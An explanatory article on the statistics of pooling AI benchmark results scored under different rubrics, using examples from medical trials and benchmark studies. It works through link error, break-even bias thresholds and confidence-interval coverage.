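# Pooling AI evaluation results scored on different rubrics: when it gains precision and when it biases comparisons

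## What it means to pool scores from different rubrics

Evaluators test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method of scoring the results. Different evaluators often score the same kind of behaviour in different ways. For example, one may count a program as correct only if it passes every test, while another asks a language model to rate it out of ten. Pooling means combining such results into a single estimate, usually of how much better or safer one model is than another. The combined estimate uses more data than either source alone, so it is less affected by chance. But it also depends on an assumption about how one kind of score converts into the other, and if that assumption is wrong, adding more data will not correct the estimate.

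Suppose two models, A and B, write short programs. On one dataset of 164 tasks, a strict checker runs each program and records a pass or a fail. A passes 50% of the tasks and B passes 42%. On another dataset, with different tasks of the same kind, a language model reads each program and scores it from 1 to 10. A averages 7.5 and B averages 6.5. An evaluator wants to estimate the true difference between the two models' pass rates. The checker's results give a rough estimate of 8 percentage points, and the evaluator wants to know whether the 1-to-10 scores can make it more precise.

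### Terms

A *rubric* is the full rule that turns a model's output into a score, including the criteria, the scale and the way of combining several attempts. "One point if the program passes every test at the first attempt, otherwise none" is a rubric. A *judge* is the person, program or language model that applies a rubric to an output, so the example has two judges, the checker and the language model. A score also depends on the benchmark's version, the prompting method, the computing budget and the date, according to *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026).

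The *estimand* is the quantity the evaluator wants to estimate, such as the chance that A solves a new programming task of this kind. The *primary score* is the score on the rubric in which the evaluator will state the comparison, here the checker's pass rate. The *auxiliary score* is a score on a different rubric that the evaluator includes as extra data, here the mark out of ten. The choice of primary score depends on the question, and someone who cared mainly about readable code might well choose the marks.

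A *link* is the assumed relation that converts auxiliary scores to the primary scale. Temperature gives the simplest case, and the US National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) uses it to explain the idea: Fahrenheit equals 32 plus 1.8 times Celsius, so 35 degrees Celsius is always 95 degrees Fahrenheit. A linear link like this has two parts, an *offset* (the 32) and a *scale factor* (the 1.8). In general,

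primary score = offset + scale factor × auxiliary score.

Subtracting one temperature from another cancels the offset, so a rise of 10 degrees Celsius is always a rise of 18 degrees Fahrenheit. Subtracting B's score from A's also cancels the offset, provided that it is the same for both models. If the evaluator assumes that one mark is worth 10 percentage points of pass rate, the one-mark gap between A and B becomes a gap of 10 percentage points. The temperature formula is exact, but anyone linking two tests has to estimate the link and will get it at least slightly wrong.

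*Precision* is how little an estimate would vary if someone repeated the evaluation with fresh tasks and fresh answers. The usual measure is the *standard error*, which is roughly how far the estimate from one repetition typically falls from the average of them all. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates this for HumanEval, a programming benchmark that also has 164 questions. For a model that answers half of them correctly, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 164), or about 4 percentage points. The difference between two such models has a standard error √2 times as large, about 5.5 points. It must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level, so the 8-point gap between A and B is not significant.

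*Bias* is the error that would remain on average over endless repetitions. For example, a judge that adds half a mark to every long program will consistently favour models that write long programs. The bias that matters most for pooling is *link error*, the error that a wrong link introduces into the auxiliary estimate of the difference between two models. If one mark is worth 7 points of pass rate but the evaluator assumes 10, a one-mark gap between two models will be overstated by a link error of 3 points.

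*Mean squared error* combines the two kinds of error by adding the variance (the square of the standard error) to the square of the bias. Suppose the converted estimate from the marks has a standard error of 4 and a link error of 3. Its mean squared error is 16 + 9 = 25, the same as that of an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 5. The checker's own estimate has a mean squared error of about 30. So a source with a known flaw can still be the more accurate of the two, but if its link error exceeds a break-even value, borrowing from it does more harm than good.

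### Why evaluators pool

Many test sets are too small for the comparisons people want to make. Halving a standard error takes four times as many questions, and new questions and expert judges cost money. Some cheaper remedies should come before pooling. If both models answered the same questions, the evaluator can compare them question by question, which removes much of the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes this as a "free" reduction in variance. On HumanEval, by Wang's figures, pairing lowers the detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and averaging over many answers to each question lowers it further, to between 2 and 4. Averaging cannot remove the error that comes from which 164 questions happen to be in the test set. Reducing that error takes more questions, which someone else may already have asked and scored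 under another rubric.

Other benchmarks have become too easy. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest level yet observed. They placed 29 of 60 language benchmarks in their two highest bands of saturation. The count depends on their convention of treating a test set of *n* questions as if it held only √*n*, so that 10,000 questions count as 100. With the full *n*, more than four fifths of the benchmarks fall in a different band, though the order from least to most saturated stays much the same. Under either convention, evaluators who want to separate the leading models need newer tests, which often come with new rubrics.

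According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), Indian models show their strongest results on MMLU and MATH-500, two older tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on either. Comparing these models with Indian ones therefore requires another benchmark.

Public evaluation results have very large gaps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered public scores for 188 models and 316 benchmarks and found scores for only 7.6% of the possible model and benchmark combinations. Even after they merged near-duplicates and dropped the models and benchmarks with the fewest scores, the remaining table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks was 23.3% full. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*,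 examined Every Eval Ever, a public store of results for individual test questions, and found that 59% of model pairs share no benchmark.

A table of public scores is also a pool, because scores listed under the same benchmark's name can come from different judges, test versions and harnesses (the software that puts the questions to the model). Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a change of harness alone can move a score by more than 5 points. That is about the size of the standard error of a difference on HumanEval, but adding questions reduces only the standard error.

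### The same problem in testing and medicine

Statisticians use the term *data fusion* for the general task of combining data from different sources, which may have recorded different things about different people, to estimate a quantity of interest. *Data Integration in Causal Inference* (Shi, Pan and Miao, 2021) lists larger samples and greater precision among the reasons for doing this. But data fusion requires assumptions about how the sources relate. *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* (2024), a review of methods for adding outside data to clinical trials, concludes that no single method offers the best trade-off between precision and bias in every situation.

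Researchers in educational testing and medicine faced this problem long before AI evaluation existed. In 1972 and 1973, at the request of the US Congress, researchers linked eight commercial reading tests in the Anchor Test Study so that officials could measure pupils' progress whichever test a school had bought. According to the National Research Council, the linking work involved 21 groups of about 5,000 students, and each student took two tests. The results were obsolete by the time they came out, mainly because the tests had changed.

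Medical researchers have a similar problem with questionnaires. *Establishing a common metric for patient-reported outcomes in cancer patients* gives tables that convert simple symptom ratings to a standard scale with a mean of 50. A rating of 0 out of 10 converts to about 38 on that scale, and a rating of 10 converts to about 73. The researchers could build these tables because the same patients had answered all the questionnaires.

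### What the two datasets share

We can learn most about the link between two rubrics when two judges grade the same responses, as in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects. An automated grader had already run tests on the patches. METR then asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into such projects, whether they would merge them. They reviewed 296 patches in all. The same maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had already merged, so METR scaled the models' results by that figure. Even after this adjustment, the models' merge rates averaged about 24 points below their pass rates on the automated tests.

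METR's results suggest that the gap is not 24 points for every model. If it were, it would be a pure offset, and the difference between any two models would be the same under both rubrics. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many patches moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, so the grader's pass rate clearly rose while the maintainers' merge rate hardly moved. Across all five models, scores rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly under the maintainers' rubric, but METR treats this as weak evidence because the standard error is 5.5. The design is also limited because the maintainers saw mostly patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. A check of 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, found one issue where the grader had rejected valid work.

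Pooling helps when an evaluator grades a sample of responses on both rubrics, learns how the two scores are related, and applies that relationship to a much larger set that has only the cheaper grade. Grading every response twice does little for the comparison, because every response then already has its primary score. Epidemiologists use the same approach with disease tests. Graham, Carone and Rotnitzky (2024), in *Towards a Unified Theory for Semiparametric Data Fusion with Individual-Level Data*, describe a survey that uses a cheap but fallible test for a disease, and a separate validation study in which every participant also gets the costly, accurate one. The validation study corrects the survey as long as the cheap test makes its mistakes at the same rates in the survey and the validation study, after adjusting for characteristics such as age.

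More often, two datasets have models in common but no responses. Each of these *shared models* supplies a single pair of averages, one per benchmark, so the evidence about the link grows with the number of models and hardly at all with the number of questions. The link also has to account for any difference between the tasks, not just the difference between the rubrics. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models from many benchmarks on one scale, depends on this kind of overlap. The overlap can be small. Costa had seven shared models for linking two versions of METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete, and six for linking MMLU to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. With so few, a scale factor would have to differ from one by about 25% before the data could be expected to reveal it. Detecting a 10% difference would take between 23 and 31 shared models.

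The link has to come from models other than A and B if the marks are to add anything. A linear link has two unknowns, so the scores of two models determine it exactly. Pass rates of 50% and 42% against marks of 7.5 and 6.5 give a scale factor of 8 points per mark, which only converts the one-mark gap back into the 8-point gap the evaluator already had. Where no model has taken both benchmarks, a third benchmark can sometimes link them. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, lists this among the standard designs in educational testing, in which one group takes test X and an anchor test, and another group takes test Y and the same anchor.

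Sometimes there is no bridge either, and the datasets share at most the models under comparison. This is true of the example of A and B as it stands, and of two trials of treatments for opioid addiction that Parikh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to combine in *A Cautionary Tale on Integrating Studies with Disparate Outcome Measures*. One trial, with 540 patients, measured withdrawal on a subjective 16-symptom scale. The other, with 360, used an 11-symptom scale administered by a clinician. No patient had a score on both, so the link between the scales could not be estimated from the data and had to come from medical knowledge or assumption. Parikh and colleagues compare three linking assumptions of different strength and find that only the strongest improves precision in large samples, at the risk of bias if it is wrong.

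## Three strengths of linking assumption and what each buys

Parikh and colleagues wanted to know which of two medicines for opioid addiction leaves patients with milder withdrawal symptoms. Their primary study, X:BOT, was the larger of their two trials and randomly assigned equal numbers of patients to injected naltrexone or to buprenorphine-naloxone taken under the tongue. In the auxiliary study, POATS, every patient took buprenorphine-naloxone.

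Patients in X:BOT rated their own symptoms, such as nausea and stomach cramps, while clinicians in POATS scored signs such as pulse rate and pupil size. Higher scores mean worse withdrawal on both scales.

POATS cannot compare the two medicines by itself, because nobody in it took naltrexone. It can only improve the estimate of how severe withdrawal is on buprenorphine-naloxone, and only after someone converts the clinicians' scores to the patients' scale.

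### The linking equation

Nobody observes the severity of withdrawal directly. The slides that Parikh and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, show it as a *latent outcome*, one that researchers can only infer from measurements. Suppose that the average score on each scale rises in a straight line with the severity, M:

patients' score = a₁ + b₁M

clinicians' score = a₂ + b₂M

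Solving the second equation for M and putting the result into the first gives

patients' score = β + α × clinicians' score,

where α = b₁/b₂ is the scale factor and β = a₁ − αa₂ is the offset. The paper leaves out M and assumes the link itself:

E[Y(t) | x] = α(x) × E[W(t) | x] + β(x).

Here Y is the primary score, W is the auxiliary score, t is the treatment, x is the set of characteristics recorded before treatment, such as age, and E is the average. The scale factor and the offset can differ between older and younger patients, but not between treatments. If naltrexone relieved nausea without changing the pulse, its patients would do better on their own scale than the link predicts, and the equation would not hold. In AI evaluation, the model takes the place of the treatment, so the link must be the same for models A and B.

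Pooling the trials also requires that patients with the same recorded characteristics would have the same average scores in either trial. POATS recruited people dependent on prescription opioids. If they differed from the X:BOT patients in some unrecorded way, the pooled result would be biased even if the scales were linked perfectly.

### What each assumption buys

Parikh and colleagues compare three states of knowledge about α and β. The examples in this table come from their slides.

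| What the researchers know | Where this might hold | What pooling adds |
|---|---|---|
| Both α and β | Biochemical systems with a lot of prior research | A lasting gain in precision |
| Only β | Medical scales that share a zero | A gain in small samples, which fades |
| Neither | "Almost every other scenario" | No gain |

Even fixed conversion rules can be hard to apply to published results. A growth chart converts a child's body mass index into a percentile, but trials usually publish averages, and the average percentile cannot be calculated from the average index alone. *Mapping between measurement scales in meta-analysis* (Davies, Ades and Higgins, 2024) deals with conversions between measures of this kind.

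For each row of the table, Parikh and colleagues calculate the *efficiency bound*, the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples. Let I₀ be the information about the treatment effect in the primary study and I₁ the information in the auxiliary study. If the link is fully known, the bound falls from 1/I₀ to 1/(I₀ + I₁). If α is unknown, the bound stays at 1/I₀ no matter how many patients the auxiliary study has.

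The small-sample gain comes from a different use of the auxiliary data. The researchers use the auxiliary study to learn how patients' characteristics predict the clinicians' score. They then predict that score for every patient in the primary study, and use the primary data to fit the α that best converts the predictions into patients' scores. This explains some of the variation between patients, which leaves less noise in the comparison of treatments. The gain fades when the primary study is large because the researchers can then learn the same pattern from the primary data alone.

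Their condition for a gain of this kind is

n₀^(1/(2+ω) − 1/(2+ω_α)) + (n₀/n₁)^(1/(2+ω)) < 1,

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the primary and auxiliary studies, ω measures how complicated the relation between characteristics and scores can be, and ω_α does the same for the scale factor. Take ω = 2, ω_α = 0 and 10,000 auxiliary patients. With 100 primary patients the left-hand side is 0.63, so pooling should help. With 10,000 primary patients it is 1.1, and the condition fails. It also fails whenever the auxiliary study is the smaller of the two, as POATS is. However, the condition compares upper limits on the errors, so pooling may still help when it fails.

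The researchers also simulated cases where the assumed link was correct. The estimator that used the known value of α did best, especially when there were many patient characteristics or the auxiliary study was relatively large. The estimator that fitted α did better than using the primary study alone only in small samples.

An AI evaluator could borrow in the same way by using the marks out of ten to learn which kinds of programming task are hard, then adjusting the checker's pass rates for difficulty. The evaluator would not use the marks to judge how far apart A and B are. The adjustment would add little if both models had attempted the same tasks and the evaluator had paired their results.

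### Why the scale factor matters so much

To see where the gain comes from, let d be the true difference between A's and B's pass rates. The checker estimates d, and the marks estimate kd, where k is the number of marks per percentage point, the reciprocal of the scale factor. If one mark is worth 10 percentage points, k = 0.1. The offset drops out because it is the same for A and B.

Let x₁ be the checker's estimate and v₁ its variance. In the example, x₁ is 8 points and v₁ is about 30. Let x₂ be the gap in marks and v₂ its variance, and suppose x₂ is 1 mark with a standard error of 0.4, so v₂ = 0.16.

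If the evaluator knows k, then x₂/k is a second estimate of d, with variance v₂/k². The best combination weights each estimate by the reciprocal of its variance, and the variance v of the result satisfies

1/v = 1/v₁ + k²/v₂.

With k = 0.1, the marks give an estimate of 10 points with a variance of 16. The combined estimate is 9.3 points and its standard error is 3.2, compared with 5.5 for the checker alone. The difference between A and B is now statistically significant.

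If the evaluator does not know k, the natural approach is to look for the values of d and k that fit both results best, by minimising

(x₁ − d)²/v₁ + (x₂ − kd)²/v₂.

But for any d other than zero, setting k = x₂/d makes the second term zero. A true difference of 2 points fits the one-mark gap exactly if a point is worth half a mark, and so does a difference of 20 points if a point is worth a twentieth of a mark. The best estimate of d is therefore still 8, with a standard error of 5.5, and neither number would change if the judge had marked a million programs.

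The marks can still help show which model is better. If k is positive, meaning that models with higher pass rates also get higher marks, a clear lead in marks shows that A is ahead. From the checker's results alone, an evaluator with no prior opinion would put the chance that B is better at about 7%, and precise marks could remove most of that doubt. So ranking two models takes a much weaker assumption than measuring the gap between them.

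When the auxiliary data cover both models, the comparison needs only the scale factor α, because the offset β cancels. Parikh and colleagues' formula for the fully known link therefore contains α but not β. POATS covers only one medicine, so there is no second average to cancel the offset, and the researchers need both.

Their result for a known β may be too pessimistic. The derivation treats the average score in each study as a separate unknown, so it never uses the offset to connect the two averages. If marks and pass rates were exactly proportional, with zero on one meaning zero on the other, the ratio of A's pass rate to B's would be 7.5 to 6.5 whatever the value of k. The checker's two pass rates add up to 92, and dividing 92 in that ratio gives 49.3 and 42.7. The difference is 6.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.7, half that of the checker alone, so I₁ would add information.

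But proportionality is a strong assumption, and it is false in this example. The marks start at 1, and a judge might well give 3 out of 10 to a readable program that fails every test.

### Gains when the outcomes are identical

If two studies record exactly the same outcome, the scale factor is one and the offset is zero, so the link between them cannot be wrong. Li and Luedtke (2021), in *Efficient Estimation under Data Fusion*, worked out the best possible precision in this case. They also simulated nine data sources, where one matched the target population completely and others matched it in some respects. With the fully matching source alone, their most flexible method estimated the treatment effect with a variance of 0.170. Adding some of the partly matching data reduced the variance to 0.154, and adding all the usable data reduced it to 0.137.

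These variance reductions of about 10% and 20% lowered the standard error by only 5% and 10%. A correct assumption about the outcome helped more than the extra data. When Li and Luedtke assumed a linear model, which was true in their simulation, the variance fell to 0.101 without pooling and to 0.064 with all the data.

They also combined two trials of the same HIV vaccine that used the same laboratory test to measure immune responses. Phambili contributed 93 people and STEP contributed 979. Adding STEP's data reduced the standard errors of Phambili's estimates by roughly 30%, while adding Phambili's data to STEP's made much less difference.

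If precision depended only on the number of people, going from 93 to 1,072 would have reduced the standard errors by about 70%. The actual reduction was smaller because STEP could only help show how immune responses vary with characteristics such as age. The mix of people in the Phambili population still had to be estimated from Phambili's own 93. Similarly, another benchmark's results may show an evaluator how models do on each kind of task, but not how common each kind is in the work the evaluator cares about.

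Li and Luedtke tested whether people with the same characteristics responded alike in the two trials. They found no strong evidence of a difference, though with a sample of 93 the test would probably miss a moderate one. They recommend using outside knowledge rather than such tests to decide what to pool, because basing that decision on the data makes the final uncertainty harder to calculate.

### When the assumed scale factor is wrong

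According to Parikh and colleagues, a wrong α biases the estimate by

(assumed α − true α) / true α × true difference.

If a mark is worth 7 points and the evaluator assumes 10, the auxiliary estimate from the marks overstates every difference by 43%. Averaging it with the primary estimate reduces this bias. The bias is zero when the two treatments are equally good, so a wrong scale factor cannot create a difference where none exists.

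That reassurance applies only if the auxiliary study includes both medicines. With POATS, the researchers have to convert an average score for one medicine, so the error in the converted score is the error in α multiplied by that whole average. For example, if the clinicians' average were 5, changing α from 0.6 to 0.7 would move the converted average by half a point, even if the two medicines were equally good.

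To choose α, the researchers matched published severity bands, which range from mild withdrawal (5 to 12 on the clinicians' scale and 1 to 10 on the patients' scale) to severe withdrawal (above 36 on the clinicians' scale and 21 to 30 on the patients' scale). They assumed that zero means no withdrawal on both scales and fitted a line to the midpoints of the bands, which gave α = 0.61.

Other researchers draw the bands differently. *Characterizing withdrawal from long-acting injectable buprenorphine* uses both scales, but counts anything above 20 as severe on the patients' scale, which runs to 64. Fitting a line to the midpoints of its bands gives an α of about 1.1, mainly because the top band extends to 64 instead of stopping at 30. This equally reasonable guess lies outside the range of 0.31 to 0.92 that Parikh and colleagues tried to see how much the answer changed.

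Their estimates for the two trials were as follows.

| Method | Estimated difference | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| X:BOT alone | −0.18 | 1.52 |
| With POATS, α fitted to the data | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| With POATS, α set to 0.61 | −1.08 | 1.41 |

Setting α to 0.61 narrowed the interval by only 7%, but it moved the estimate by 0.9 points and turned a result close to zero into a statistically significant one. When the researchers varied α, the interval included zero for all values above 0.75.

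These numbers are weak evidence about how much pooling helps, because they are inconsistent. The paper gives estimates between 0.33 and 0.50 across the range of α, which includes 0.61, yet its estimate at 0.61 is −1.08. It defines the difference as naltrexone minus buprenorphine-naloxone, with lower scores better, so −1.08 should favour naltrexone, but the paper concludes the opposite. The published formula for the pooled estimate gives no weight to an auxiliary study in which everyone took the same medicine, so that formula cannot have produced the change. The mathematical results and the simulations do not depend on this case.

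### How shared models restore the gain

An unknown k is much less of a problem when other models have scores on both rubrics. One pair of models gives two measured differences and two unknowns, d and k. A second pair adds two measurements but only one unknown, its own d, as long as k is the same for both pairs. There are then four measurements for three unknowns, and the extra measurement carries information about k.

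The next table shows how quickly precision returns in the example. It assumes that the shared models' marks have a standard deviation of 1.5, that their scores are as accurate as A's and B's, and that all the models lie on one straight line apart from chance variation.

| What the evaluator knows about the scale factor | Standard error of the A–B difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 points |
| An estimate from 3 shared models | 3.4 points |
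| An estimate from 10 shared models | 3.3 points |
| Its exact value | 3.2 points |

Three models are nearly enough here because A and B are only one mark apart. The scale factor estimated from three models has a standard error of almost 2 points per mark, which adds little to the uncertainty about a one-mark gap but would add much more if the two models were five marks apart.

This precision depends mostly on the assumption of a single line. If each model, including A and B, also departs from the line by about 5 points for model-specific reasons, such as a style that the judge favors, the standard error rises to about 4.6 points. Adding more shared models would hardly reduce it, because their scores provide no information about how A and B depart from the line.

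AI evaluators are much better placed than the medical researchers to collect these scores. Nobody can go back and score a POATS patient's symptoms on the other scale, but an evaluator can regrade a model's saved outputs under a second rubric and can run any model that is still available on a second benchmark. The main obstacle is usually the cost of the primary rubric, especially if it needs expert judges, but the evaluator may have to pay to grade only a few shared models.

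Medical researchers can do something similar if they plan for it. *Operational definition of precipitated opioid withdrawal* reports an experiment that recorded both withdrawal scales for the same participants, and Parikh and colleagues name such a "bridge" dataset as a next step. In *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, Fu and Green (2025) recommend considering measurement when designing a study, because using several measures of the same outcome made the estimates in their application more precise and more robust.

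## How much link error a comparison can bear

A source with a flawed link is worth pooling only if its link error is below a break-even value. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues call this value the *bias threshold* in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022). For the simplest pooling method, a short calculation gives the exact threshold.

### The break-even rule

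Let x₁ be the primary estimate of A minus B, with variance v₁ and no bias. Let x₂ be the auxiliary estimate after conversion to the primary scale, with variance v₂ and link error b, and suppose that the two estimates are independent. Inverse-variance weighting, which the previous section used for the checker and the marks, gives the auxiliary estimate the weight

w = v₁ / (v₁ + v₂).

The pooled estimate then has a variance of v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂), which is lower than v₁ by v₁²/(v₁ + v₂). That is the gain. The cost is the squared bias, w²b², or v₁²b²/(v₁ + v₂)². Pooling lowers the mean squared error when the cost is smaller than the gain, and dividing both by v₁²/(v₁ + v₂) leaves b²/(v₁ + v₂) < 1. So the condition is

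b² < v₁ + v₂.

The right-hand side is the variance of x₂ − x₁, so pooling helps exactly when the link error is smaller than the standard error of the difference between the two estimates.

For the programs of models A and B, v₁ was about 30 and v₂ was 16, so the break-even link error is √46, or 6.8 points. With the 3-point link error from the earlier example, pooling cuts the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) from 5.5 points for the checker alone to 3.8. Using the marks alone would be riskier, because it would improve on the checker only if b² + 16 were less than 30, which means a link error below 3.7 points. Averaging can help at larger link errors because only part of the link error carries into the average.

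The rule also applies when the link error is random. In the previous section's example, models depart from the line by about 5 points, so the departures of A and B combine into a typical link error of 5√2, or 7.1 points, just over the limit. An evaluator who ignored the departures and pooled with the usual weights would have a typical error of 5.6 points, slightly worse than without the marks. To get down to the previous section's 4.6 points, the evaluator has to know about the departures and give the marks less weight.

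### The same link error at 500 and 5,000 items

Now suppose both models score near 60% and each rubric has 500 independent items per model. The standard error of the difference is then √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 3.1 points. The table compares this case with one where every sample is ten times as large. The last two rows assume a link error of 3 points.

| | 500 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, primary data alone | 3.1 points | 1.0 point |
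| Standard error, pooled | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Break-even link error | 4.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Typical error, pooled with the wrong link | 2.7 points | 1.7 points |
| How often a nominal 95% interval covers the truth | 89% | 42% |

With 500 items, pooling reduces the typical error from 3.1 points to 2.7 despite the wrong link, but with 5,000 it raises the error from 1.0 to 1.7. Pooling stops helping at about 1,070 items, so a link that was accurate enough for a small evaluation may be too inaccurate for a large one. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize leaderboards that respond to unreliable judges by running more comparisons, since the extra data only narrow the interval around a biased estimate.

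If only the auxiliary dataset grows, the limit falls much less. With 500 primary items it can never drop below 3.1 points, the standard error of the primary estimate. A 3-point link error therefore stays just within the limit however large the auxiliary dataset is. With 50,000 auxiliary items per model, pooling lowers the root mean squared error only from 3.1 points to 3.0. But the pooled estimate then comes almost entirely from the auxiliary data, and its 95% interval extends only 0.6 points either side of a value that is about 3 points off, so the interval will almost never contain the true difference.

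A comparison can pass the break-even test and still have an untrustworthy confidence interval. Even when the two sources are equally precise, a link error exactly at break-even reduces the coverage of a 95% interval to 83%. An evaluator who plans to report an interval, or to call a difference significant, needs a smaller link error than one who only wants a good estimate.

### Giving the auxiliary data less weight

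The limit of v₁ + v₂ belongs to inverse-variance weights, which are the best weights only if the link is exactly right. For any other weight w on the auxiliary estimate, the same algebra gives

b² < 2v₁/w − v₁ − v₂.

A smaller weight lets the comparison tolerate a larger link error. Halving the weight in the 500-item example raises the break-even link error from 4.4 points to 7.6. If the link is correct, halving the weight raises the standard error only from 2.2 points to 2.4, so it seems worthwhile for anyone unsure of the link.

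If the evaluator knew the size of the link error but not its direction, the best weight would be the one that Oberst and colleagues give, which for independent estimates is

w = v₁ / (b² + v₁ + v₂).

For a 3-point link error, this is 34% with 500 items and 9% with 5,000, compared with 50% under inverse-variance weighting. Pooling then never does harm, but with 5,000 items it barely helps, since the typical error falls only from 0.98 points to 0.94.

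In practice nobody knows b, so some methods estimate it from the disagreement between the sources and adjust their weights accordingly. *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* tested such methods in simulations that combined a trial of 300 people with observational data on 1,200. Most of these methods helped while the bias was below about two standard errors of the trial's own estimate, but did harm over a range of larger biases. If precision depended only on the number of people, plain inverse-variance weighting would stop helping at about 1.1 standard errors.

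### Paired items lower the limit

The figures so far assume that A and B answered different items. If they answered the same ones, the variance of the difference is

SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B,

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across items. This formula comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance when the two standard errors are equal. That seems to be typical, because Wang compared a very large number of model pairs and found that on many benchmarks the paired variance is close to p(1 − p)/N, where p is a model's accuracy and N the number of questions. SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, follows this pattern.

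Pairing within each rubric therefore reduces the primary standard error at 500 items from 3.1 points to 2.2, and the break-even link error from 4.4 points to 3.1. The 3-point link error was well below the break-even value without pairing, but is almost equal to it with pairing. Pairing is still worth doing because it makes the primary estimate more precise, though the auxiliary data can then contribute less.

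Averaging each model's score over repeated answers to the same questions has the same effect. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the choice of questions typically contributes less than half as much to the paired standard error as the randomness of the models' answers. Averaging over enough answers to remove nearly all of that randomness would cut the standard error by more than half. If the same held at 60% accuracy, the limit on link error for 500 paired questions would be 1.4 points or less, no higher than the limit for 5,000 unpaired questions.

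Questions that come in groups, by contrast, raise the break-even value. Several reading-comprehension benchmarks ask many questions about each passage, so a model that misreads one passage may get several questions wrong. For one of these benchmarks, DROP, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports a standard error of 1.34 points when the grouping is taken into account and 0.44 when it is not. An evaluator who treated the questions as independent would set the break-even value at about a third of what it should be, and might reject a useful source.

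When the two rubrics grade the same responses, x₁ and x₂ are correlated. The rule as stated in words still holds if the evaluator adjusts the weights for the correlation, but the variance of the gap between the estimates becomes v₁ + v₂ − 2c, where c is their covariance. In the unpaired 500-item example, a correlation of 0.5 would lower the break-even link error to 3.1 points and raise the best possible standard error from 2.2 to 2.7. Pooling's gain in precision and the link error it can tolerate both shrink because the second set of scores partly repeats the first.

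### Why the data rarely reveal a harmful link

To guard against link error, an evaluator could test whether the two estimates differ significantly and pool them only if they do not, a procedure known as test-then-pool. If the link is right, x₂ − x₁ should differ from zero only by chance.

The standard error in this test equals the break-even link error. At break-even, the expected gap between the estimates is therefore one standard error, but a two-sided test at the 5% level needs a gap of 1.96 standard errors. The test would detect a link error of that size only about 17% of the time, and it would raise a false alarm 5% of the time even if the link were perfect. A result of "no significant difference" is therefore only weak evidence of which side of break-even the link error is on.

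Collecting more items does not change the 17%, because it lowers the break-even value and the smallest detectable error by the same factor. In the unpaired 500-item example, the test has an even chance of detecting a link error of 8.6 points, but pooling with an error that large makes the mean squared error 2.4 times that of the primary data alone. For an 80% chance, the link error would have to be about 12.3 points, which would raise that ratio to 4.4.

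Oberst and colleagues explain why a better test can't get around this. The natural estimate of the bias is x₂ − x₁, whose variance is v₁ + v₂ when the sources are independent. This is never less than v₁, so the link error is at least as hard to measure as the difference between the models. If the primary data were good enough to measure the link error precisely, the evaluator would have little need for the auxiliary data. Oberst and colleagues find that methods that adapt to the data do worst when the bias is large enough to do damage but too small to detect easily.

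*Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues proved a similar result for confidence intervals in 2021. Unless the researcher already has reason to believe that the bias is small, no interval that is valid whatever the bias can be shorter than the primary-only interval by more than a constant factor, even with an enormous auxiliary dataset.

The evaluator therefore needs another source for a bound on the link error, such as shared models or an understanding of how the rubrics work. A simple and slightly cautious way to use the bound is to widen the pooled interval on each side by w times its value. With 500 unpaired items, equal weights and a bound of 3 points, the pooled interval extends 4.3 + 1.5 = 5.8 points each way, compared with 6.1 for the primary data alone, so most of the apparent gain in precision is lost. With 5,000 items, the pooled interval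 would extend 2.9 points each way and the primary interval 1.9, so the evaluator should leave out the auxiliary data.

### Offsets cancel only when the mix is the same

The offset cancels in a comparison only if both models are scored on the same mix of rubrics. Suppose every model scores 10 points higher on a lenient rubric than on a strict one. If half of model A's items and half of model B's are scored on the lenient rubric, both averages rise by 5 points and the difference between them stays the same.

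Suppose the lenient rubric raises scores by 10 points and supplies 80% of model A's items and 20% of model B's. A's average rises by 8 points and B's by 2, which creates a false gap of 6 points in A's favour. If A were really 4 points worse than B, it would appear 2 points better. With 1,000 items per model and a true accuracy of 60% on the strict rubric, two equally good models would look significantly different about four times in five.

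Comparing A with B separately under each rubric and then averaging the two differences fixes this, because each rubric has the same weight for both models and the offset cancels within each comparison. This loses some precision, since each comparison uses 800 items from one model and only 200 from the other. The standard error is 2.7 points, compared with 2.1 for an even split of the same number of items. If A had only lenient scores and B only strict ones, no comparison within a rubric would be possible, and the estimated gap between the models would include the full 10-point offset.

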